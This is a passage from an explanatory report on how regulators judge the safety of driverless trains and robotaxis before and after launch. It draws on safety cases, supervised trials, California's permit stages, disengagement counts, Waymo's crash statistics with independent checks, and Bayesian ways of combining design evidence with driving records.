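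The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot make rules. In 2019, after a fatal collision involving an Uber test car, it recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from every company testing on public roads and evaluate each one. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP, in which outside assessors would have reviewed participating companies' safety cases and safety management. It later withdrew the proposal, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA is now revising its guidance and may add chapters on safety cases and safety management, which would also be voluntary. The public can comment until July 2027.

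Federal officials do review some vehicles in advance. If a design does not meet a federal standard, for example because it has no steering wheel, the manufacturer can apply for an exemption. One way to qualify is to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption on this basis in July 2026, allowing it to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) sets out an approach in which the first authorisation can limit a company to a small operation, and NHTSA can widen or change the terms later. A robotaxi converted from an ordinary car can avoid this review if it still meets the equipment standards, regardless of how well its software drives.

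Texas long allowed driverless vehicles without a special permit, but under a law passed in 2025, a company needs authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before using them commercially. The company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, reach a minimal risk condition and record data, and that they meet federal standards and are insured. It must also provide a plan for first responders. The state does not require a safety case or a minimum number of test miles. It can restrict, suspend or cancel the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

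The Texas system is quick and lets officials intervene, but they get their main evidence only after the cars are on the road. A company's signed statement makes it easier to hold the company to account if the statement proves false, but it provides little evidence of whether the car can, for example, detect an ambulance siren.

### The Nimrod objection

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them already know the answer they want. The standard example is the RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

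The Ministry of Defence accepted BAE Systems' safety case for the Nimrod the year before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to the ministry.

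Nancy Leveson of MIT argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports this and explain away the rest. She argued that engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe. A robotaxi company may have more reason to reach a favourable conclusion than the Nimrod's engineers did, because it cannot launch without one.

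Independent review of a safety case helps only if the assessor reads the evidence and can refuse to accept it. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it supported the safety case without properly checking it. The assessor of Copenhagen's Cityring read the evidence and withheld final acceptance until the test results arrived. A company that is paid to review a safety case but cannot stop the launch is closer to QinetiQ's position.

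A second reply is to make the applicant write down the evidence against its own case. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed that engineers record doubts about each claim, called defeaters, and either answer them or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. In the robotaxi fragment, one defeater would be that all the recordings come from dry weather, and another would be that a parked fire engine has no siren running. This gives the reviewer a list of known weak points, but the applicant still chooses which doubts to record. Fire crews might well think of the parked engine before the company's engineers do, which is a reason to let the crews comment on the list.

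Regulators can also compare the company's claims with the fleet's record in service. Suppose the company claimed at most one missed ambulance in 1,000 encounters, and the fleet then misses 12 in its first 5,000. At the claimed rate, it would miss about five on average, and the chance of missing 12 or more would be less than 1%. The company should withdraw the claim and correct the system, or stop operating where the misses occur.

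Fatal crashes, unlike missed ambulances, are too rare to count in a quick check, so researchers look for warning signs that occur more often. The European Commission tested two such measures on recordings of ordinary American driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. When comparing one crash with one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead was right about which was riskier about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83% of the time. Because crashes are so much rarer than normal driving, most alarms from either measure would still be false.

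Service data also miss failures that nobody notices. A car that never detected an ambulance may record nothing unusual, so the company needs reports from ambulance crews as well as its own logs.

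## Supervised operation before the attendant is removed

Because a company can finish a safety case before its system enters normal service, regulators usually want a trial period first, in conditions where a mistake is less likely to hurt anyone. The mining company Rio Tinto kept drivers in the cabs of its self-driving ore trains for more than a year. Sydney's metro operator ran a new line to its timetable with no passengers. In California, robotaxi companies test with a safety driver and then with an empty driver's seat before they may sell driverless rides.

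### Rio Tinto's ore trains

Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system runs trains on about 1,700 km of track between 16 iron-ore mines and the coast of Western Australia. Each train has 240 wagons, is 2.4 km long and weighs 35,500 tonnes when loaded, according to *Regulator approval process for autonomous heavy haul freight trains in Australia* (Doggett, 2018), a presentation by a director of ONRSR. Unlike a metro, the railway is open to its surroundings. It has 42 public road crossings and 61 private crossings used by farms and utilities, according to National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

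TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous trains get regulator's go-ahead in Australia* (2018) reports that testing began in earnest in 2014 and that software problems delayed the project in early 2016. ONRSR and the company worked through four stages, which Doggett calls passive, driver assist, attended and driverless. The names suggest the equipment first ran without controlling the train, then helped the driver, and then drove while the driver watched.

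The attended stage began in early 2017. ONRSR approved the first driverless running in steps, from one movement in a yard to a series of journeys in controlled conditions. In October 2017 a train ran almost 100 km from Wombat Junction to Paraburdoo with nobody on board, according to RailTech's *Rio Tinto gains accreditation for autonomous train operations* (2018). Mining Technology reported that ONRSR staff helped supervise the run.

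By the time ONRSR approved driverless operation in May 2018, Rio Tinto's trains had run more than 3 million km autonomously, and in early 2018 about 65% of all train kilometres were autonomous (Rio Tinto, 2018). A driver was on board for nearly all of the autonomous distance. Rio Tinto had publicly reported only one fully driverless journey (iTnews, *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval*), which covered about 100 km.

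Australian rail law sets no minimum distance, so ONRSR had to judge when the company had provided enough evidence. Its officers visited the railway repeatedly over 18 months. They examined equipment in the field, watched trials and visited the laboratory where engineers tested the signalling software, according to ONRSR's *Annual Report 2017–2018* (2018). They also consulted the project's independent safety assessor. Lido Costa, AutoHaul's principal engineer, told the National Rail Skills Hub that the project had assessors in Australia, England, France and Italy, and that getting ONRSR's approval was one of its biggest challenges.

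Doggett lists what ONRSR considered, including several jobs that drivers do largely unnoticed. ONRSR looked at "lookout protection", in which a person watches for trains while colleagues work on the track. A driver who sees the workers can sound the horn or brake. It also considered a collision detection system, since a train this heavy could hit a car without the control centre knowing. Other items were level crossings, staff training and whether the supplier had passed on enough knowledge for Rio Tinto to maintain the system.

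A train driver may be unable to stop in time to avoid a collision at a level crossing. A loaded train travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 0.15 m/s² needs about 1.6 km to stop, so a driver who sees a truck on the crossing 500 metres ahead will almost certainly hit it. Barriers and warning lights do more to prevent such a collision than a person in the cab, although the driver can still sound the horn and call for help afterwards.

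Doggett said that ONRSR had "no precedent" for the final step from attended to driverless trains and held "robust internal debates" about it. The approval came with conditions, which he did not list. Rio Tinto then introduced driverless trains in phases. The trains delivered their first ore in July 2018, according to Rail Express, and ONRSR continued to inspect and audit the operation.

Three million kilometres is only a little over a year of running. Even if that distance included no accidents of a given kind, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their rate at one per million kilometres, or two to three a year at the same pace. A driverless Rio Tinto train later ran into the back of a stationary train and derailed 22 wagons, according to Mining Monthly's *May 13 robot train derailment still under investigation*. If an accident like this happens once every few years, a year of supervised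 running will probably not reveal it.

### Sydney's rehearsals

Sydney opened its first driverless metro line in 2019 and extended it under the harbour and the city centre in 2024. The new section had never had drivers to remove, so the operator first ran trains there without passengers, a stage railways call trial running. During this stage, staff operate the finished line to its timetable and rehearse failures and emergencies.

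In early July 2024, the state government set 4 August as the target for opening the 15.5 km section. The operator still had more than 100 exercises to complete, or about four a day, according to NSW Government's *Target opening date set for new Sydney Metro City* (2024). In some, emergency services practised evacuating stations and trains. In others, staff switched to a different timetable during a disruption, managed crowds for a major event, or abandoned the main control centre and kept trains running from the back-up one.

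On 30 July, five days before the planned opening, the government postponed it. The line had undergone more than 11,000 hours of tests, but four exercises with the fire service were outstanding, according to *The New City and Southwest Metro Line Will No Longer Open* (Boon, 2024). ONRSR (2024) said it was still assessing evidence for the safety case "as it arrives" and was not responsible for setting the target date. The section opened on 19 August.

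Four exercises held up the line after 11,000 hours of tests, but those hours provided little evidence about rare failures. If each was an hour of one train running, and a certain dangerous failure never occurred, the upper limit on its rate would be one in about 3,700 hours. With 40 trains running 20 hours a day, that would allow one failure every four or five days. Assurance against dangerous signalling failures therefore has to come from the design evidence, as it did in Copenhagen.

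A single evacuation exercise can reveal problems that would recur in every real emergency, such as firefighters being unable to open a tunnel door or reach the controller by radio. The fire service was also one of the few participants from outside the railway, so its exercises tested arrangements that the operator could not check alone.

A successful drill is weaker evidence than a failed one, because participants know that the smoke is harmless and that somebody will ask them to leave the train. Real passengers may refuse to abandon luggage, open a door too soon or walk the wrong way.

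### Lines that already have drivers

An operator converting an existing metro cannot easily close it for months of trial running. Paris kept Line 1, its oldest metro line, open during conversion. Workers installed platform doors, mostly at night, while drivers still ran all the trains. The first driverless trains entered service in November 2011 and shared the line with driven trains until December 2012. Nuremberg had already run driverless U3 trains among driven U2 trains on the track the two lines share, and it had converted the U2 as well by early 2010.

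During mixed running, the control system must keep driverless and driven trains apart, even though a driver may respond late or stop in slightly the wrong place. On a line with platform doors, passengers cannot get off a train that stops in the wrong place. The operator has to train staff for both types and decide who deals with a driverless train that breaks down in front of a driven one.

Mixed running also provides a better comparison than most tests. Both types of train serve the same stations and crowds, so differences in delays, door faults and emergency stops are easier to attribute to the trains. The comparison is still imperfect because a driver a few minutes ahead may report smoke or a damaged rail, which protects the driverless train behind until the last driven train is withdrawn from the line.

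Some operators install equipment for unattended operation but keep staff on board. Glasgow's Subway upgrade included new trains, signalling and platform barriers, and aimed to make unattended operation possible, according to the Office of Rail and Road. London's Docklands Light Railway was also built to be able to run unattended, but keeps its attendants. A system's technical capability therefore does not reliably show whether its operator has made the case for removing staff.

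### California's stages

California has turned supervised running into a sequence of permits with fixed distances.

| Stage | Distance required beforehand: car | Distance required beforehand: heavy truck |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None | None |
| Testing with nobody in the driver's seat | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Commercial deployment without a driver | A further 50,000 miles without one | A further 500,000 miles without one |

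A driverless car needs at least 100,000 miles in total across the stages, and a heavy truck needs at least a million. Truck companies can drive most of these miles in other states but must complete 200,000 in California, according to Inside Global Tech (2026). Low-speed vehicles, such as campus shuttles, need at least 10,000 miles at each stage.

The company also has to report what happened during those miles. For a driverless car, the California DMV asks for reports of collisions, hard braking and "immobilizations" (when the car stops and needs a person to intervene) from the previous 12 months. The DMV can refuse the permit if the results suggest an unreasonable risk, even if the company has reached the minimum distance.

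A large company can drive 50,000 miles quickly. Cars with testing permits together covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV (2026). That is about 50,000 miles every two days. A small company with five cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need more than three months to drive that far.

Once the safety driver is removed, the company needs equipment and staff that supervised testing does not require. It must continuously monitor the vehicle's condition and data link, have a back-up communications network, and explain what the vehicle will do if the link fails. For cars and other light vehicles, staff must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and be able to stop the vehicle or have it moved.

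Companies can meet the DMV's mileage requirements without carrying members of the public, because passenger service needs a separate permit from the CPUC. In 2018 the CPUC created two pilot programmes, one with a safety driver and one without, in which companies could carry the public but not charge for rides. In 2020 it added two deployment programmes that allow fares, again one with a driver and one without. The DMV's new rules did not change the CPUC's requirements.

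The two sets of permits produce different evidence. A service with passengers exposes the company to problems that test miles may not, such as riders falling asleep, leaving a door open or trying to get out in moving traffic. The company can learn from these problems at a small scale before it has thousands of riders.

### The seven changes that need a new application

A deployment permit covers the service that the company described. Under the California DMV's rules, the company must apply again before it does any of the following:

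1. Changes or adds an SAE level of automation.
2. Uses a new type of road.
3. Raises the vehicle's maximum speed by more than 15 mph.
4. Operates in a new geographic area.
5. Removes a restriction listed in the permit, such as a ban on driving in fog.
6. Adds a new make or model of vehicle.
7. Changes the days or hours of operation.

For each application, the company must update its safety case and test a car for at least 25,000 more miles across the intended domain. For a heavy truck, the requirement is 250,000 miles, up to 200,000 of which can be driven in other states.

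The list does not include replacing the driving software. A company could therefore have to drive 25,000 miles to extend its service by an hour in the evening, but need no new application to update the program that decides when to brake. This is practical because developers release software often, and requiring a fixed mileage for every version would delay safety corrections as well as risky changes. The DMV has to rely on the company's own testing, its safety management and later incident reports to catch a bad update.

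The speed threshold is also generous. A company could go from 35 to 50 mph, which doubles a car's kinetic energy, without a new application because the increase does not exceed 15 mph. This applies only if the company does not also add a new type of road or lift a restriction.

### What 50,000 miles can reveal

A test of 50,000 miles without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 17,000 miles. That bound is about 60 times the rate at which vehicles with human drivers are in injury crashes. American police record about 1.7 million injury crashes a year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, and most involve more than one vehicle, so the average vehicle is in one about once every million miles.

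A car that has injury crashes ten times as often as the average human driver, or once every 100,000 miles, would still have about a 61% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. At the same rate, the chance of completing a heavy truck's 500,000 miles without one is below 1%. City streets have more injury crashes per mile than the country as a whole, so it takes fewer miles to show that a robotaxi is dangerous, but still more than 50,000.

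The table uses the same arithmetic to show the chance of seeing an event at least once during the test, assuming that the event occurs at random and at a steady average rate.

| Average distance between events | Chance of seeing one in 50,000 miles | Chance of seeing one in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 10,000 miles | 99% | Almost certain |
| 50,000 miles | 63% | Almost certain |
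| 100,000 miles | 39% | 99% |
| 1 million miles | 5% | 39% |

During supervised operation, a company will find out if its car often brakes for shadows, blocks junctions or loses its data link in a particular street. These faults matter even when they hurt nobody, because a fault that occurs once every 10,000 miles would occur ten times a day in a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day.

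Supervised running also gives staff time to learn their new jobs. Rio Tinto wrote more than 1,000 documents on operating and maintaining AutoHaul. It formed a team of drivers, train controllers and maintenance workers who helped find bugs and prepared their colleagues. Costa said the company delivered the training shortly before people needed it, because otherwise they would forget it. Rio Tinto also kept some drivers to move trains in yards and recover those that broke down. A regulator can check these arrangements by watching staff handle a few breakdowns, without waiting for the trains to run millions of kilometres.

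### Why California stopped counting takeovers

Safety drivers take control much more often than vehicles crash, so even a short test can produce enough takeovers to compare. California, whose rules call these takeovers "disengagements," published the counts every year, and newspapers often used them to rank companies.

But the number of takeovers depends on the driver as well as the car. Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure. They do so every 1,000 miles, and one takeover in 100 prevents a crash, so without a driver its cars would crash every 100,000 miles. A second company tells its drivers to wait as long as they safely can. They take over every 10,000 miles, and one takeover in five prevents a crash, so without a driver its cars would crash every 50,000 miles. The second company appears ten times as good by number of takeovers, but its cars would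 crash twice as often.

The distance a car travels between takeovers also depends on the streets it drives on. Nuro, which supplies technology for a robotaxi service with Uber, averaged 2,044 miles between takeovers in 2024 and 646 in 2025, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which used DMV data. Nuro's software might have become worse, but the company might also have moved its cars to harder streets, introduced a new vehicle or told its drivers to be more careful. Only worse software would be a clear reason to withhold a permit, and the totals alone don't show whether that was the cause.

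Publishing a ranking can make testing more dangerous, because a company that wants a better figure has a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening. The company can also improve its average by driving more miles on easy roads.

The California DMV dropped the requirement in its 2026 rules, saying the reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights". Companies now report a takeover during testing only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that stopped the system from driving reliably. Developers had asked for this change to avoid reporting routine and precautionary takeovers.

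The new measure excludes many harmless events but leaves more to the company's judgment. Suppose a driver brakes because the car does not seem to have noticed a cyclist. Engineers may have to simulate the next few seconds to find out whether the car would have stopped, and the result depends on how they model the cyclist. If the car would have hit the cyclist even though every component was working, the company might also argue that nothing had malfunctioned. Such mistakes are the functional insufficiencies that worry NHTSA and are among the most important for a regulator to know about.

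Investigating each takeover is more useful than counting them. If engineers find that several involved cyclists overtaking on the right, they can correct that weakness and test again. A regulator could ask for a sample of these investigations, including the recordings, and would learn more from them than from the average number of miles between takeovers.

### When the driver leaves

During supervised testing, the crash record reflects the combined performance of the car and its safety driver. Suppose a car makes an error that would cause a crash once every 20,000 miles, and the driver corrects 19 out of 20. Together they will crash about once every 400,000 miles, so they have an 88% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a crash. If the company then removes the driver and changes nothing else, the car has a 92% chance of crashing at least once in the next 50,000 miles.

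Safety drivers may also be better than average. A draft of California's testing rules from the California DMV (2026) required a clean recent driving record and training in recovering from hazardous situations. Good drivers make testing safer, but they also make an unsafe car look better. But people find it hard to keep watching a machine that seldom needs intervention. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test crash had been looking at a phone. A regulator cannot assume that safety drivers catch a fixed share of errors, because that share may fall as the car improves and the driver relaxes.

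Removing the driver also adds parts to the system. Someone must answer the emergency telephone, notice that a car has stopped and arrange to move it. The data link matters more. Passengers may behave differently when no employee is present, and police officers can no longer speak to a driver. Testing with a safety driver provides no real record of how any of this works, even if the driving software is identical.

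This is the main reason for having a separate driverless stage and making its first step small. ONRSR began with one train in a yard, then helped supervise a journey of less than 100 km. California requires a company to complete the second 50,000 miles with the driver's seat empty before it can launch its first commercial driverless service.

California is less strict about later expansions. The company can complete the extra 25,000 miles for a new area entirely with safety drivers on board, so it could open in a new city without any driverless testing there. Its software and remote staff would have experience of driverless operation elsewhere, but the new city's firefighters would not encounter a driverless car until after the service had started.

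## Crash records from vehicles already running unattended

Commercial fleets, unlike test fleets, can drive far enough to measure how often their cars injure people. Waymo reports on its *Safety Impact* web page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than the company estimates human drivers would have had in the same areas.

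| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | About 183 | About 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | About 80 | About 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

The figures include crashes in which somebody else was at fault, for both Waymo and the human drivers. An injury to anyone involved counts, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

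### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, so the results don't cover freeway driving. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

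The human crash rate used for comparison is based on the number of vehicles in crashes, because counting crashes would make the rate too low. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, the police record one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure.

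Next they adjust for location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix of miles would average 4.8. Waymo divides each city into a fine grid and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there.

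The adjustment has a large effect. Waymo's injury-crash rate varies fairly little among its five areas, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction relative to the benchmark is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the benchmarks differ.

Finally, the researchers correct for crashes that drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so they multiply the recorded number by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be about 74%. The researchers do not correct the airbag or serious-injury figures because they have no comparable estimate for them, so those comparisons probably favour human drivers slightly.

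Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo still cannot match the benchmark by time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also covers all drivers, not only the "competent and careful" ones in the UN rules. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people in the same way because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### How much could be chance

Waymo models crash counts with a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for rare events, and publishes 95% confidence intervals. Three serious crashes could plausibly come from a fleet whose long-run average over that distance was anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Human drivers would be expected to have 58, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%. The range for the 183 injury crashes is narrower, from about 79% to 85%.

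Waymo uses a binomial method to compare the two crash rates directly. If its cars and human drivers crashed equally often per mile, Waymo's share of all the crashes should match its share of the miles. The method tests how far the actual share departs from that. Human drivers cover billions of miles, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller number of crashes.

These intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo has no interval for the estimate of unreported crashes, which may differ between cities.

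Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reported that its vehicles had injury crashes at intersections 96% less often than human drivers, and crashes that injured pedestrians 92% less often.

### Independent checks

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took a different approach to unreported crashes in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read the reports on 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the vehicle had been an ordinary car. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

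Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval, 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower. In Austin, Waymo's overall rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for Waymo over human drivers, of 35% for all reportable crashes and about 76% for injury crashes. They put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's choice is reasonable,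 since dense streets have more crashes, but a regulator should ask how the result changes with the area chosen.

Teoh and colleagues also noticed that 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by the same 82%.

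The IIHS researchers still had to use Waymo's own mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crash types, so it can include every company that reports crashes. This method cannot show whether a fleet crashes less often overall. But intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of a fleet's total if the fleet has cut them by more than other crashes, and the paper's results agree with Waymo's on this.

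Insurance claims provide another check, because people claim for many crashes that they never report to the police. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims. The larger covered 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers generally, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These results are less independent than the IIHS study, and the 92% figure is based on only two injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 26. By the same Poisson calculation, the true reduction could be as low as 72%.

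### What critics dispute

Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the safety advantage was still unproven and that, even if it was real, cities had better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Streetsblog NYC (2026) pointed out that traffic injuries in San Francisco had not fallen since Waymo arrived. The city recorded 2,896 injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27.

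Citywide crash totals are a poor test of a small fleet's safety. In 2024, Waymo's cars drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco, while people drove almost 10.5 billion on ordinary roads in the wider urban area. Waymo's share was larger within the city, but normal changes in traffic, speeding or police reporting could still hide its effect on the totals. Critics are right that a low crash rate does not guarantee fewer injuries. If robotaxis replace train journeys or drive long distances empty, the added traffic cancels some of the benefit.

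The crash data also leave out harm that involves no collision. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such a delay could be fatal, but incidents like this rarely appear in the crash reports Waymo must file.

### Who hits whom

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 24 crashes, somebody hit the Waymo from a different direction. Two did not involve contact with a Waymo, and responsibility was mixed or unclear in the remaining four.

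Waymo wrote the descriptions, so they may present its cars favourably. But the pattern fits the IIHS data, in which Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often than human-driven ones, and the uncertainty interval for that figure includes zero.

The review found that when a Waymo contributed to a crash, it had usually stopped in a bad place. In October 2025, one entered a freeway by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. A driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. A safety case that assumes every stop is safe would not account for this kind of crash.

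### Deaths

Waymo's total is now within 2% of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock required as evidence that a fleet is no more deadly than American drivers. Its cars, however, have been in at least three fatal crashes:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A speeding Tesla hit a Waymo that had stopped legally, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about accidents involving robots. It describes Waymo as not at fault.
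- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian and fell into the road, according to the crash report filed with NHTSA. Another car then struck the motorcyclist, and its driver fled, as Boing Boing (2025) reported.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** A car hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, relays the company's account that its car had seen him about 150 feet ahead and begun to slow. Police found nobody at fault, according to a Forbes report cited by Axios.

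The 271.3 million miles include two known fatal crashes. They exclude the Dallas crash, which happened after June 2026 in a city that Waymo's published figures do not yet cover. The 3 in the rule of three applies when there are no fatal crashes. With two, it rises to 6.3, which raises the mileage Kalra and Paddock calculated from 275 million to about 580 million.

Their benchmark counted people killed, while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, so the IIHS data allow a closer match. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the record suggests fewer deaths but falls just short of the usual 95% standard. The estimate of six may also be too high, because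 the human figure includes fast suburban roads, where Waymo drives less. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to test its effect on deaths.

Another driver caused both crashes, but leaving them out would be fair only if the benchmark also left out fatal crashes that somebody else caused. If half of the human total fell into that group, the benchmark would drop to 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo would then have no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 1.1 as well, so the result would still be borderline.

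Measuring the death rate accurately is much harder than showing that it is below the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet about as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate its rate to within 20%, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would take 44 years to drive 8.8 billion.

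### When the software and the city change

Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software, including older ones no longer in use. It argues that recent versions carry more weight because the fleet has grown. The total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and the first six months of 2026 account for 37% of the current record. The overall reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82% after those miles were added. If the reduction over the 2026 miles had been only 70%, the overall figure would have dropped to about 78%.

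One month of driving gives a regulator about 17 million miles of data. At Waymo's average rate, those miles would include 11 injury crashes, compared with about 63 for human drivers. A software update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would therefore show up quickly. An update that raised the injury crash rate by 50% would be harder to detect, because it would lead to about 17 crashes, and the old software would have at least that many by chance in about one month out of 16. Human drivers average less than one fatal crash per 17 million miles, so a regulator can learn almost nothing about fatal crashes from a month of data.

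A low average can also hide a high crash rate in particular places or at particular times. Suppose a fleet does 1% of its driving past schools at the start and end of the day, and has 20 injury crashes per million miles there, five times the human rate. If it has 0.5 per million everywhere else, its average is about 0.7, roughly 82% below Waymo's benchmark. A regulator who saw only the average would approve a service that was much more dangerous to schoolchildren than human drivers are.

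Waymo's one crash in such a setting happened in January 2026, when one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, reported that the child had come out from between two stopped vehicles and that the car was travelling at 17 mph. Waymo told regulators that the car had braked to 6 mph before the impact. According to Understanding AI, the crash happened during drop-off time, 40 feet from a zone with a 15 mph limit. One crash cannot show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers near schools. To compare them, a regulator would need the miles each drives near schools at drop-off time. Waymo could supply that figure for its own cars, but nobody records it for human drivers.

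### Combining earlier evidence with miles

When a fleet starts running, a regulator already has design analysis, simulations and test results. Bayesian statistics can combine these with the driving record, most simply by treating the earlier evidence as if it were extra driving.

An assessor might treat Waymo's design evidence as equivalent to 100 million miles with one fatal crash. Adding the real record gives three crashes in 371.3 million miles, or 0.8 per 100 million. The assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.7, which is better than the human rate of 2.2. A more sceptical assessor might treat the same design evidence as 100 million miles with five fatal crashes. That raises the estimate to 1.9 and the 95% limit to 3.2, so this assessor could not rule out that the cars are deadlier than human drivers. The two assessors would reach different decisions from the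 same driving record, so an applicant has to justify the starting assumption as carefully as the data.

Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor does not have to specify a complete set of prior beliefs. In the simplest case, the assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the fatal-crash rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*. The calculation then uses the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. After *m* miles without a fatal crash, the confidence that the rate is no higher than an acceptable limit *p* is at least

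*θ*e^(−*εm*) / [*θ*e^(−*εm*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pm*)]

If the limit is Kalra and Paddock's human rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles and the goal is one-tenth of that rate, an assessor who starts 90% confident that the system meets the goal would need about 76 million miles without a fatal crash to become 95% confident that it is within the limit. One who starts at 50% would need about 300 million, slightly more than Kalra and Paddock required with no prior evidence. Design evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving required, but only if it is strong. After a fatal crash, the assessor also has to state the lowest rate the system could have, because a system that never fails could not have produced the crash.

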